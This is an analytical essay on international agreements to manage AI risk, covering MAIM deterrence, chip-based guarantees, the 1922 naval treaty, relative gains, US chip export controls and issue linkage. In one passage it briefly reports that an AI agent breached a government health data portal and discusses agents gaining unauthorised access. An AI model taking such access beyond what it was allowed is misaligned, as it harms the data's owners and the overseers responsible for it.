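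The threat works only if AI projects remain vulnerable, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept both superpowers vulnerable to nuclear retaliation. An earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI* (2025), warns that if states protect their projects too well against hacking and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable.

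MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds the most serious problem in its red lines, the limits that a state must not cross. Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. But developers automate their research gradually, so no single step clearly crosses that line, and a rival state that waited to be sure might have very little time to respond. The rival would also have to judge from outside whether the line had been crossed. In theory it could threaten sabotage to force the other state to accept inspectors, but MIRI points out that this is circular, because without inspectors the rival would not know when to carry out its threat.

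Sabotage may also only delay a project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to the last good one. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed but did not stop them. Such a delay would be a partial success for stability, because the commitment problem is worst when power shifts quickly. It would do less to prevent catastrophe, since both projects could eventually produce a dangerous system.

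Other critics also doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival state's progress will be harder to observe than MAIM assumes. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that a victim may be unable to identify its attacker or retaliate. He also finds it unclear whether MAIM is a prediction of what states will do or a recommendation.

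Deterrence through sabotage seems to be both a prediction and a proposal. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while its rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They expect states to threaten sabotage anyway, and want to channel that impulse into a more stable form of deterrence. There is little evidence for the prediction so far. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that sabotage has typically happened in wartime. MIRI likewise asks why governments are not already using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress, beyond their controls on chip exports.

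MIRI would move the red lines to an earlier stage, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could then see a violation much sooner and have more time to respond. But this would also forbid far more AI development, coming close to the halt in MIRI's draft treaty. If MIRI is right, a workable system of deterrence would need much the same limits as a strict agreement with a minimal aim.

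### Guarantees built into chips

Hardware could make it harder for a government to break its promises. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips that contain an extra processor protected against tampering. This processor could prove to other governments how the chip had been used, or stop the chip from running forbidden computations. In one version, the rules could change only if all participating states, or a large share of them, signed an update. A state that pulled ahead could not rewrite the rules alone, though it could slowly escape them by making new chips without the extra processor.

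Chips of this kind could support two sorts of assurance. The first is a balance-of-power guarantee, which would prevent any state from getting too far ahead. It might require states to share access to their best models, for example, or to accept the mutual off-switches described earlier. Aarne and Petrie compare these switches to a less explosive version of MAIM, and expect lagging states to use them mainly as leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

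A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader keep its advantage as long as it did not threaten other states' independence. The leader could promise to leave their nuclear deterrents intact, or not to deploy other powerful new offensive weapons. A drone might carry proof that its software would not let it take part in an attack. Aarne and Petrie call the drone proof one of their most speculative ideas, partly because a strike on enemy territory can be defensive.

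Leading states would much prefer to offer a sovereignty guarantee, because it would let them keep benefiting from better AI. Lagging states have reason to reject it because of the same commitment problem that the negotiations are supposed to solve. They may be able to list today's threats to their deterrents, but someone could later invent a weapon that the agreement does not cover. By then they would face a far richer and more advanced rival and have less leverage to demand new terms. They may therefore insist on a balance-of-power guarantee while they are still strong enough to get one.

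The parties would also have to trust the chips. Two rival blocs could each supply a processor for every device, and the device would lock if its two processors disagreed. Inspectors could also take random samples from the factories. If they examined one chip in every thousand, they would have about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of a thousand compromised chips (1 − 0.999^1000). Even so, one state might secretly find a way around the rules. It could then refuse to sign any update that would fix the flaw, while everyone else remained bound.

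For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement in which chips only verify behaviour may be more stable than one in which chips enforce it. If one side cheats, the other can stop complying as soon as it finds out, so there is less to gain from cheating. But the agreement then depends again on each side remaining willing to keep it, whereas chips seemed useful for the commitment problem because they might bind a state that had changed its mind.

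Aarne and Petrie also use a simple model to estimate when states would keep an agreement. They assume that each side values winning the race about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power, and that breaking the agreement first gives it up to a 75 per cent chance of winning. Under these assumptions, they find that a perceived chance of catastrophe as low as 10 per cent could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If the existing balance is worth 1, victory 1.5, and defeat and catastrophe 0, then breaking the agreement is worth 1.125 before accounting for the chance of catastrophe, and stops being worthwhile once that chance exceeds about 11 per cent.

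But a leader who valued victory three times as much as the present balance of power would break the agreement unless the chance of catastrophe was above 56 per cent. The model is therefore encouraging only if governments are fairly content with that balance.

### A treaty against war

The proposed Universal Global Peace Treaty addresses the fear of attack most directly. Draper (2020) set out its terms in a preprint, before the journal article by Carayannis and Draper. The treaty's main text would commit states to lasting peace, and each state would also have to accept at least one of five optional protocols. The protocols would forbid nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber war, including war with superintelligent AI; forbid conventional war between states; end declarations that a state of war exists; and commit states to negotiate an end to existing international and civil wars. The treaty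 would come into force once 40 states had ratified it.

The proposal relies partly on social pressure. The political scientist Giovanni Mantilla studied British and American archives to learn why the two countries joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war. He found that officials weighed their national interests but also worried about public opinion and their standing among other states. Draper expects a peace treaty to work similarly. By accepting more of the protocols, states would signal peaceful intentions and give their rivals less reason to strike first.

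The United Nations Charter already forbids most wars between states. The treaty would rely on the UN Security Council, which also enforces the Charter, to enforce its first two protocols by sanctions and then by force, so the United States and China could each veto enforcement. Forty other states could also bring the treaty into effect without the United States or China.

The Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 suggests that a general promise may do little by itself. Its members renounced war as an instrument of national policy, but Japan, an original signatory, invaded Manchuria in 1931. A peace treaty might do more if states already trusted each other or if the treaty also limited their power. Without such limits, the weaker state in Fearon's example would still have to rely on its rival's good intentions.

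### Battleships and the peace of the Pacific

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 combined limits on weapons with political assurances. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning expensive battleships. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American ships if the others also made cuts. The resulting treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of battleships and similar large warships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With few exceptions, the five countries agreed not to start building any more of these ships for ten years.

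The Japanese navy had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage but got only 60. In return, the United States agreed not to build new fortifications on its islands in the western Pacific, including the Philippines and Guam, and Britain accepted a similar limit at Hong Kong. Without strong bases nearby, the larger American fleet would have struggled to fight in Japanese waters, so Japan could feel fairly secure despite its smaller fleet. In the terms Aarne and Petrie use for AI, the treaty combined a balance-of-power guarantee with something close to a sovereignty guarantee.

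Companion treaties dealt with the disputes that might have led to war. The United States, Britain, Japan and France promised to respect each other's Pacific islands and to consult in a crisis. Nine countries, including China, agreed to respect China's independence and to allow all nine equal access to trade there. An expansive agreement on AI might similarly pair limits on computing power with promises about nuclear deterrents and a procedure for handling crises.

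The limits held for more than a decade and stopped a costly race in battleships. They needed no inspectors because battleships take years to build and are hard to hide in a shipyard. But the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, smaller warships of up to 10,000 tons, so the navies competed in those instead. A further treaty in 1930 limited cruisers, and many Japanese officers considered its terms humiliating. A nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted them, fatally wounding him.

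When Japan occupied Manchuria, it broke its promise to respect China, but no other party forced it to withdraw. Japan then demanded equality with the United States and Britain under the naval treaty, and in December 1934 it gave two years' notice that it would leave. It was at war with China by 1937 and attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941.

The 1922 treaty gave all three main naval powers something they wanted, and relations in the Pacific were calmer for most of a decade, though Japan's leaders at the time had other reasons to prefer cooperation. Its political assurances did not last once Japan's leaders wanted different things. This supports Bull's view that arms control depends on the political relations behind it. It also suggests that assurances can reduce a government's fears but do much less to limit its ambitions.

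### Rank, measurement and the leader's consent

Japan's exit is good evidence for the objection that agreements of this kind freeze a hierarchy. A treaty that gave the United States and China most of the world's AI chips would secure their position, and other states might come to resent it as Japanese officers resented their ratio. Negotiators could let the ratios change as other countries develop, but the leading states would then lose some of the reassurance that led them to sign. A sovereignty guarantee avoids part of the problem because it does not fix any state's rank. Japan's government accepted a lower rank in 1922 when the other terms kept the country safe, so a lagging state may tolerate inequality in AI as long as it is confident of its security.

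It may also be impossible to measure power in AI well enough to divide it, whereas negotiators in 1922 could compare battleships by weight. In their chapter for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors could not check one without exposing economic and military secrets. They call this a "dead zone" for arms control. They want leading states and companies to form a cartel that would make military systems recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks, rather than limit AI itself. Companies might join to sell to governments and avoid exclusion from valuable markets.

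This objection is serious for any attempt to balance overall power in AI. Governments can count chips, but two countries with equal numbers may have very different algorithms. It is less serious for narrower promises, such as keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons or limiting missile defences, because negotiators would not have to agree on who was ahead. Even these promises are hard to verify if the relevant weapons consist mainly of software. States may also compete in whatever the agreed measure leaves out, as they did with cruisers in the 1920s.

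Finally, the leader may refuse to give up its advantage. In Fearon's example, the stronger state gains by promising 0.3 only because the weaker state would otherwise attack. If the leader thinks the weaker state is bluffing, it can promise nothing, wait, and keep 0.9. MAIM partly addresses this, since a believable threat of sabotage would give the leader a reason to bargain. Uncertainty about who will lead would also help, because two governments that each see a fair chance of falling behind might both want protection for the loser. But they would have to agree before the race had a clear winner.

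The United States proposed the naval limits agreed in 1922 even though it had the industry to build more warships than anyone else. Secretary of State Hughes knew that Congress did not want to pay for them. Private investors cover much of the cost of AI and expect large profits, so an American president who accepted limits on it would save comparatively little public money and would have to disappoint some of the country's most valuable companies. American consent is therefore probably harder to win now.

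### Stability through one state's lead

Some theorists think a large gap in power is safer than a balance. In *World Politics* (1958), the political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued that war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger nears the dominant state in power. In 1999, William Wohlforth applied a similar idea to the years after the Cold War. He argued that the United States was so far ahead that no other state could hope to challenge it, so the great powers had less reason to compete.

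In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States and its allies needed a comfortable lead in AI over authoritarian rivals, partly so that they could slow down when safety required it. Six months of testing would erase a two-month lead but not a two-year one. He added that once its lead was secure, the United States could offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for limits on dangerous uses. In 2024, as Rendall and colleagues note, a commission set up by Congress to monitor relations with China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

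The argument is reasonable about what a secure lead might do, but weaker on how to get one. While the leader is pulling ahead, its rivals can still attack, and in Fearon's account this is when the weaker state decides to fight. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an open bid for an AI monopoly to provoke sabotage for the same reason. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States might lose the race, and that the winner might lose control of the system it built.

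The calm of the 1990s is also an imperfect precedent for an American lead in AI. The United States had the strongest army and the largest economy, but Russia and China kept nuclear weapons and could still deter an invasion. An American lead in AI might be just as peaceful if it left those deterrents intact, but a lead large enough to overcome them would frighten both countries much more and give them strong reason to act before it arrived. In 2025, MIRI estimated the American lead at about six months, which would leave little time for extra safety work but might be enough to alarm China.

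## When states share an interest but disagree about it

Minimalists appeal to states' common interest in survival, and supporters of an expansive aim also appeal to their common interest in stability. States have a common interest in an outcome if each would be better off with it than without it. They need not gain equally or want it for the same reason, and a government may not even realise it has the interest. Even governments that all say they want the same thing can therefore disagree about a lot.

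States can disagree about whether they share an interest at all. A government that thinks losing control of AI is impossible will see no benefit in a treaty to prevent it. Better evidence might change its mind, but agreement on the facts does not guarantee action. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) points out that scientists largely agree about climate change and states still find it hard to act. He adds that AI moves faster and that there is no consensus about it.

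Governments that agree a danger exists may still disagree about what it includes. When the United States and China agreed on their incident channel, for example, they had not settled which incidents to report. Analysts gave VOA different answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Australia has already said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. A similar breach that did no damage would meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's.

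States also weigh their shared interest in avoiding catastrophe against other interests. Britain made safety the theme of the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. By the 2025 meeting the theme had become "action", and Chesterman writes that many attendees thought the meeting was more like a trade show. India, the next host, emphasised AI's impact and the distribution of its benefits. Catastrophe had become a lower priority, though these governments had not declared that it no longer mattered.

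An agreement may also require some states to give up more than others. In the long-running UN talks on autonomous weapons, the states most able to deploy such weapons had the most to give up, and Chesterman observes that they tended to be the least willing to accept limits, even non-binding ones.

Finally, governments can disagree about who should decide what the common interest requires. The MIRI draft could provoke this dispute because it gives the United States and China vetoes. A Kenyan minister might agree that the draft's rules would protect Kenya, but object that two foreign governments had decided how much risk Kenyans should run.

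A test that convincingly shows a model is dangerous could persuade a government that doubts the danger, but it would not settle a dispute between two governments that already accept the danger over which of them should give up more.

### Two treaties, both better than none

Suppose the leading state in AI and a state just behind it both want limits. Treaty X would freeze each country's total computing power, which favours the leader, and treaty Y would cap every training run at the same level, which favours the follower. Each state values the treaty that favours it at 4 and the other at 2, but both get nothing unless they sign the same one.

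| | Follower signs X | Follower signs Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader signs X** | Leader 4, follower 2 | Both 0 |
| **Leader signs Y** | Both 0 | Leader 2, follower 4 |

Both states want a deal, but each prefers a different one. If each insists on its preferred deal, both get a payoff of 0, although either could have got 2 by accepting the other's.

The two states can do badly even if neither is completely stubborn. If they must choose once, at the same time and without talking, the game has an equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither state can do better by changing only its own) in which each chooses its preferred treaty two thirds of the time. They then choose different treaties five times out of nine and get an average of 1.33 each, less than either would get by accepting the other's treaty.

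Farrell (2024), in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle*, connects this game to the work of the political scientist Jack Knight, who used such games to argue that power shapes social rules more than most economists think. The state that would lose less without a deal can hold out for longer. If the leader would still get 1.5 without any treaty, it would lose only 0.5 by rejecting Y, while the follower would lose 2 by rejecting X. The follower will probably give way, and the resulting treaty will benefit both states but reflect the leader's stronger bargaining position.

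Cooperation fails for a different reason in a prisoner's dilemma, such as the earlier model of Keohane's argument, where each state is tempted to cheat on terms that both already know. In the game with two treaties, neither state would gain by cheating once both had signed X, because a state that left would get nothing. Inspectors would have no cheating to find, and they could not settle which treaty the states should sign.

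An agreement on AI would involve problems of both bargaining and enforcement, because states must settle the terms before they can enforce them. Conditions that make enforcement easier can also make bargaining harder. When states expect to deal with each other for a long time, they are readier to keep a deal, as Keohane argued, but they also have more reason to hold out for good terms.

Suppose the numbers in the table are yearly gains and the treaty expires on a fixed date. With three years left, a follower that accepts X immediately gets 6 in total. If it holds out for a year, the remaining two years are worth 4 under X or 8 under Y, so waiting gives a higher expected total only if the leader is more likely than not to give in. With thirty years left, that chance only has to be above about 3.4 per cent. The MIRI draft's limits could last for decades, which would give each government a strong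 reason to fight over the original text.

The American political scientist Stephen Krasner found disputes of this kind throughout the history of global communications. He described them as disagreements about where to settle on the Pareto frontier, the set of deals that nobody can improve for one party without making them worse for another. When states could not agree on principles and one side could get what it wanted alone, they formed no common regime. The United States, for example, could photograph other countries from satellites with or without their consent. Radio frequencies were different, because two countries that broadcast on the same frequency interfere with each other and neither can solve the problem alone. States did make rules for the radio spectrum, though these changed with the balance of power.

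AI presents both situations. The United States can do a lot to keep advanced chips from China without China's agreement, but it cannot ensure on its own that no Chinese developer loses control of a model. If Krasner's pattern holds, the two countries are more likely to agree on preventing accidents than on sharing chips.

### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

In the game above, each state cares only about its own payoff. Joseph Grieco, a realist, argued in 1988 that this assumption leaves out a major obstacle to cooperation. With no government to protect them, states worry that a partner who gains more from a deal will later use the advantage against them. A state may therefore see an agreement as dangerous even if it gains from the agreement and everyone complies.

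In a simple version of this idea, a state values a deal at its own gain minus *k* times its rival's gain, where *k* measures how much it minds the rival's gain. Treaty X, which gives the follower 2 and the leader 4, is then worth 2 − 4*k* to the follower, which refuses once *k* exceeds 0.5. If *k* is 0.6 for both states, the follower values X at −0.4 and the leader values Y at −0.4, so each treaty would now be rejected by one of them. Both would still accept a treaty that gave each of them 3, which would be worth 1.2 to each. If *k* reaches 1, no division can leave both better off.

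Grieco's own formula is less pessimistic. It subtracts *k* times the gap between the two gains from a state's own gain, so an equal division keeps its full value. X is worth 2 − 2*k* to the follower, which refuses only if *k* exceeds 1.

Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that relative gains matter most when there are only two states. Suppose the follower has ten rivals and values a deal at its own gain minus 0.6 times their average gain. A deal that gives it 2, one rival 4 and the others nothing is still worth 1.76 to it. A state that refuses a deal may also see its rival make the same one with another state. This is only a little reassuring about AI, because the United States and China are well ahead of everyone else and watch each other closely. But countries such as Brazil and India have less reason to reject an agreement just because one partner would gain more.

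In the same year Robert Powell argued that a state minds a rival's gain because the rival might turn it into military force. If war is too damaging to be useful, the gain does no harm and *k* falls towards zero. On this account *k* depends on the subject of the agreement as well as the government. A government might care a great deal about a rival's chips and hardly at all about what the rival gets from a hotline. *k* therefore also depends on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrents, which is disputed. If Fearon is right that it probably can't, the United States and China can safely let each other gain.

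### The chip controls

A chip sale normally benefits both buyer and seller, so a government that forbids it gives up a gain to deny one to a rival. That makes export controls a good test of how much relative gains influence policy. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The stated motive was military, as Powell would expect. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, said the restrictions were meant to limit China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage".

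Chinese companies got around the controls by renting chips abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this practice. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send the chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

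The newsletter ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the US threshold at about 760 H100s. At peak speed, that many chips would take about fifteen days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which MIRI would ban training. The United States has therefore set this threshold at roughly the scale that a strict treaty against catastrophe might use, but applies it only to companies from China and a few other countries. A government mainly worried about dangerous models would want to limit its own companies as well.

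ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. ChinaTalk measures the rule's benefit in months of American lead. Bessent reasoned in much the same way in an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, saying that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

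Other parts of the policy fit the theory less well. China could still buy Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, with a licence. A government that counted every Chinese gain as an equal loss would not have allowed this, though one that wanted to profit from sales it considered safe might have. The rule also does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this, but doubts it will enforce the rule at all.

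The timing probably owed a lot to domestic politics. In VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to a scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive had just resigned. The law firm WilmerHale saw signs of a split within the government, because BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, the Chinese scholar Chen Hong similarly blamed domestic pressure and power struggles between departments. Doshi and Chen both have political reasons to play down the official explanation, but a former American official and a scholar quoted in Chinese state media do not often agree. Concern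 about relative gains explains why the controls exist better than it explains when or how firmly the government tightens them.

The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that Beijing threatened countermeasures, saying the rule broke understandings between the two leaders. Two days later, Trump and Xi still agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Powell's theory can explain the difference, since chips can add to a rival's military power while a promise to keep humans involved gives neither side an obvious advantage. But the promise involved little sacrifice and is hard to check, so it is weak evidence that the two rivals would accept a limit that involved much more.

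### Who benefits from harmony

American officials describe the chip controls as a matter of national security. An international limit on AI would have a grander justification, the safety of humanity, which might also suit the United States very well. Carr's objection to universal principles, mentioned earlier, applies to justifications of this kind.

In *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), Carr attacked a belief he called the harmony of interests. He traced it to economists who held that people serve the good of all by pursuing their own. The belief suited nineteenth-century Britain, whose factories could outsell everyone else's under free trade. The German economist Friedrich List replied that countries with young industries needed tariffs. At a League of Nations meeting in 1931, the Yugoslav foreign minister conceded that markets might eventually balance on their own, but said this would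 come at the expense of the weakest.

After 1918, Carr argued, politicians made the same mistake about peace. They assumed that every country had the same interest in it, so any country that disturbed it must be irrational or wicked. Britain and France could readily believe this because they were satisfied with the existing distribution of territory. But for a dissatisfied country like Germany, peace also meant keeping a settlement it wanted to change.

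"Safety" can work the way "peace" did. A state with the best models and the most chips can call for all states to stop where they are, and sincerely believe this is good for the world. A state that has just begun to build an AI industry might hear that call as a demand that it stay behind.

Carr's argument explains why a powerful state might find a principle attractive, but it does not show that the principle is false. An AI system that killed everyone would kill people in poor countries too. Still, it is reasonable to ask whether a government that invokes the common interest would make sacrifices for it. The chip controls do badly by this standard because they mainly burden other countries. MIRI's draft does better, since the United States would give up much of its lead.

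The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shows that states can resent an unequal bargain and still accept it. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons for the time being and bars all other members from having them. India called this discriminatory and has never joined, but nearly every other state has. Most of them did not want their neighbours to get the bomb, so they gained from the treaty even though the five nuclear powers gained more.

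### Who "we" are

Chesterman makes a related complaint about writing on AI governance. In his review of *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), a book of more than 600 pages by the legal researcher Matthijs Maas, he finds the word "we" more than 400 times and no mention of an architect. A reader may accept that "we" need to govern AI globally without learning why anyone with the power to do so would want to. States and companies hold different kinds of power and may have little reason to use them for the same end.

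This is a good objection to any argument that moves straight from a shared danger to an agreement. It is still reasonable to write about what the world needs. Chesterman does so himself when he says that the main gap in global governance is the lack of red lines against uncontrollable AI, though he too has to explain who would draw them.

Official AI diplomacy has involved quite a small group of countries. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, examined seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration and the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. It found that 118 countries were party to none of them, including 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group. All 29 countries in the group that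 covers Western Europe and countries such as the United States and Australia were party to at least one.

It also found that only seven countries, the members of the G7, were party to all seven initiatives. One of the initiatives was a G7 statement, so no other country could have been party to all of them. The sample also leaves out the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics adopted by all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency.

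Wide membership has not guaranteed much action. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) report in *Global AI governance* that fewer than a quarter of the countries behind the UNESCO recommendation had worked with the agency to put its policy tools into practice. In July 2026 all 193 UN members took part in an AI forum in Geneva, which Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes as the first of its kind. But a state can attend a forum without influencing what the leading AI powers do. Chesterman is a little more hopeful about such beginnings, because human rights norms also started with broad participation and shallow commitments.

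An agreement to prevent catastrophe may not need all these countries. Roberts and colleagues note that so few places can develop advanced AI that a deal between China, the European Union and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks, though it would raise questions of legitimacy. The UN advisory body, however, argues that rules must be global to work, because the technology spreads and AI incidents can involve several jurisdictions.

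The November chip rule gives the UN body's argument some support. Chinese companies trained models in Malaysian data centres, and Malaysia had not signed the Bletchley Declaration. Any treaty that required inspectors to count chips would need Malaysia's help. States excluded from drafting an agreement can also refuse to join it. Roberts and colleagues recall that some governments refused to join earlier conventions of the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, because they had no part in drafting them. These governments pressed for a UN process instead. For cybercrime they got one, and the UN General Assembly adopted a separate convention in December 2024.

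### Less disputed, or only vaguer?

Almost any government could sign a general statement against AI catastrophe, but almost every government has also accepted general principles of order in the UN Charter, which commits members to respect one another's independence and refrain from force. Minimalists sometimes conclude that survival is easier to agree on because they compare the general idea of survival with detailed plans for a balance of power. They should compare the two aims at the same level of detail.

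States can support the same general principle and still disagree seriously about what it requires. Roberts and colleagues give the example of fairness in AI, which every G20 member supports. In the European Union, they write, applying it to facial recognition means a ban, though the law as finally adopted prohibits only some uses. In China, systems that recognise people's ethnicity are still permissible in the name of social stability. "Safety" may be no clearer, since the UN advisory body lists it with fairness and transparency among the terms that have no agreed definition in AI standards.

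The Shenzhen understanding leaves the same kind of gap. Diplomats at the UN have argued for years about what "meaningful human control" over a weapon requires. An officer who has four seconds to approve a list of targets chosen by a machine is involved in the decision, but many people would not say he controls it.

Detailed rules against catastrophe are also controversial. The compute thresholds that minimalists have proposed differ by up to a factor of a million. Negotiators have sometimes agreed on very precise rules for the sake of order, such as the tonnage limits in the Washington Naval Treaty.

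States are more likely to share an interest in preventing catastrophe than in preserving a particular international order. An order settles what each state holds, so some state will usually prefer a different one, as Germany did after 1918. No government has a comparable reason to prefer human extinction. States will still disagree about how large a sacrifice prevention requires, but the sacrifice matters less if they agree that the danger is large.

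Suppose a treaty would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and each state values its survival at 100. Each then gains 10. If the treaty's limits reduce the leader's gain by 6 and the follower's by 2, their net gains are 4 and 8. The leader refuses once *k*, the weight it places on the follower's gain as a loss to itself, exceeds 0.5. If the treaty instead reduced the chance by 20 points, the net gains would be 14 and 18, and the leader would refuse only if *k* exceeded about 0.78. But a leader that thought the reduction was only 5 points would expect to lose by signing, even if it did not mind the follower's gain at all.

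The same reasoning applies to a nuclear war between great powers, which both sides would also lose, but not to a state's rank, because one state can rise only if another falls.

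## Joining aims in one agreement or keeping them apart

A state that would lose from one clause of an agreement may still sign if another clause makes up for the loss. Scholars use the term "issue linkage" for negotiating several issues together to make such trades possible. Linkage can help pass clauses that would fail alone, but it can also prevent agreement on clauses that would otherwise have passed.

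Suppose the leading state in AI and a follower are discussing a limit on how capable AI systems may become. The limit is worth −1 to the leader, which would give up some of its advantage, and +3 to the follower, which fears falling further behind. Inspections are worth +3 to the leader, which wants to know what its rival is building, and −1 to the follower, which has more to hide. Either state can veto any deal, and having no deal is worth 0 to both.

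| Matters in the agreement | Leader | Follower | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limit alone | −1 | +3 | Leader refuses |
| Inspections alone | +3 | −1 | Follower refuses |
| Capability limit and inspections | +2 | +2 | Both sign |
| Capability limit, inspections and military limits | −1 | +3 | Leader refuses |

The military limits are worth −3 to the leader and +1 to the follower, so adding them would make the leader reject a deal that both states would otherwise sign. The follower could win the leader's agreement with a concession worth between 1 and 3, such as better access to its market. But if the concession were worth 2, each state would end up with 1, less than the 2 it would get from a deal without the military limits.

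The two states might also start with a limit worth +1 to each, which both would accept on its own. If the follower insists on attaching a matter worth −2 to the leader and +1 to itself, the package is worth −1 to the leader and +2 to the follower. The leader refuses, and neither state gets the limit.

In general, a package passes if every state with a veto prefers the whole package to no agreement. Adding an issue helps if it raises one state's total above zero without pushing another's below zero. When states can compensate each other, an extra issue is worth adding only if the winners gain more from it than the losers lose. The capability limit meets this condition, since the follower gains 3 and the leader loses 1, so the follower could buy the leader's consent. Inspections take the place of a payment between governments that could never openly pay each other.

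This arithmetic assumes that the values of separate matters add up. But a capability limit may be worth much less to a state that cannot inspect its rival, so limits and inspections are hard to value separately. The arithmetic also assumes that each state gets what it was promised. A follower can expel inspectors in a day, but a leader that has let its advantage shrink cannot regain it as quickly. Finally, it treats each government as having a single set of interests, although a defence ministry may bear the loss while a trade ministry gains.

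Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, studied the effects of adding and removing issues across a variety of international cases. He found that these moves can create room for a deal, enlarge it, shrink it or destroy it. They can also give a powerful state a one-sided gain, as might happen if a state leading in AI threatened to cut off chip sales to a trailing state unless it accepted inspectors. Sebenius cautions that extra complexity and the effort of negotiating may alter these effects.

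Leaving issues out can also harm an agreement. According to Wasil and colleagues, the Trump administration objected that the 2015 nuclear deal did not address Iran's ballistic missiles or its part in regional conflicts. Iran had refused to negotiate over its missiles, so a broader deal might never have existed, but the omissions gave the narrow deal's opponents a reason to abandon it.

### Are wider agreements shallower?

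Many scholars believe that an agreement's width (how many states join) comes at the expense of its depth (how much each member gives up). In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) explained why founders might admit states in sequence, according to their preferences. For example, eleven countries might each prefer a different limit on pollution, with a majority vote setting one limit for all members. If all eleven join, the sixth-strictest country's preferred limit wins. If only the five strictest join, the third-strictest country's preferred limit wins. That limit is much stricter, and the founders can admit other countries once they are ready to accept it.

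Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, replied that this result depends on giving every member the same limit. In one of his examples, four countries would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. One of the four proposes a treaty. If it includes all five countries, the heavy polluter cuts only to 1.34, but the other three cut to 0.11 each, and the total falls to about 2.2. If it excludes the heavy polluter, those three cut only to 0.33 each, and the total is about 3.5. The three accept deeper cuts in the wider treaty because the heavy polluter gives them something in return.

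Gilligan assumes that no treaty takes effect unless every invited state accepts it. But most real treaties take effect without universal ratification, so the heavy polluter could get the outcome it would like best by staying out and polluting freely while the others cut their emissions. Unequal limits can also weaken domestic support for a treaty. In 1997 the US Senate resolved 95 to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that bound rich countries without also binding developing ones.

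The record of trade agreements is disputed. Gilligan notes that the founders of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) invited many states in 1947 and soon included India, then one of the world's most protectionist countries. But *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* finds that the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, were deepest when they had the fewest members, and that their effect on trade eventually became statistically insignificant as more countries joined. This is consistent with a trade-off between depth and breadth of membership but doesn't prove one. Later members may have gained less from joining, which would pull down the average effect even if the founders cooperated as much as before.

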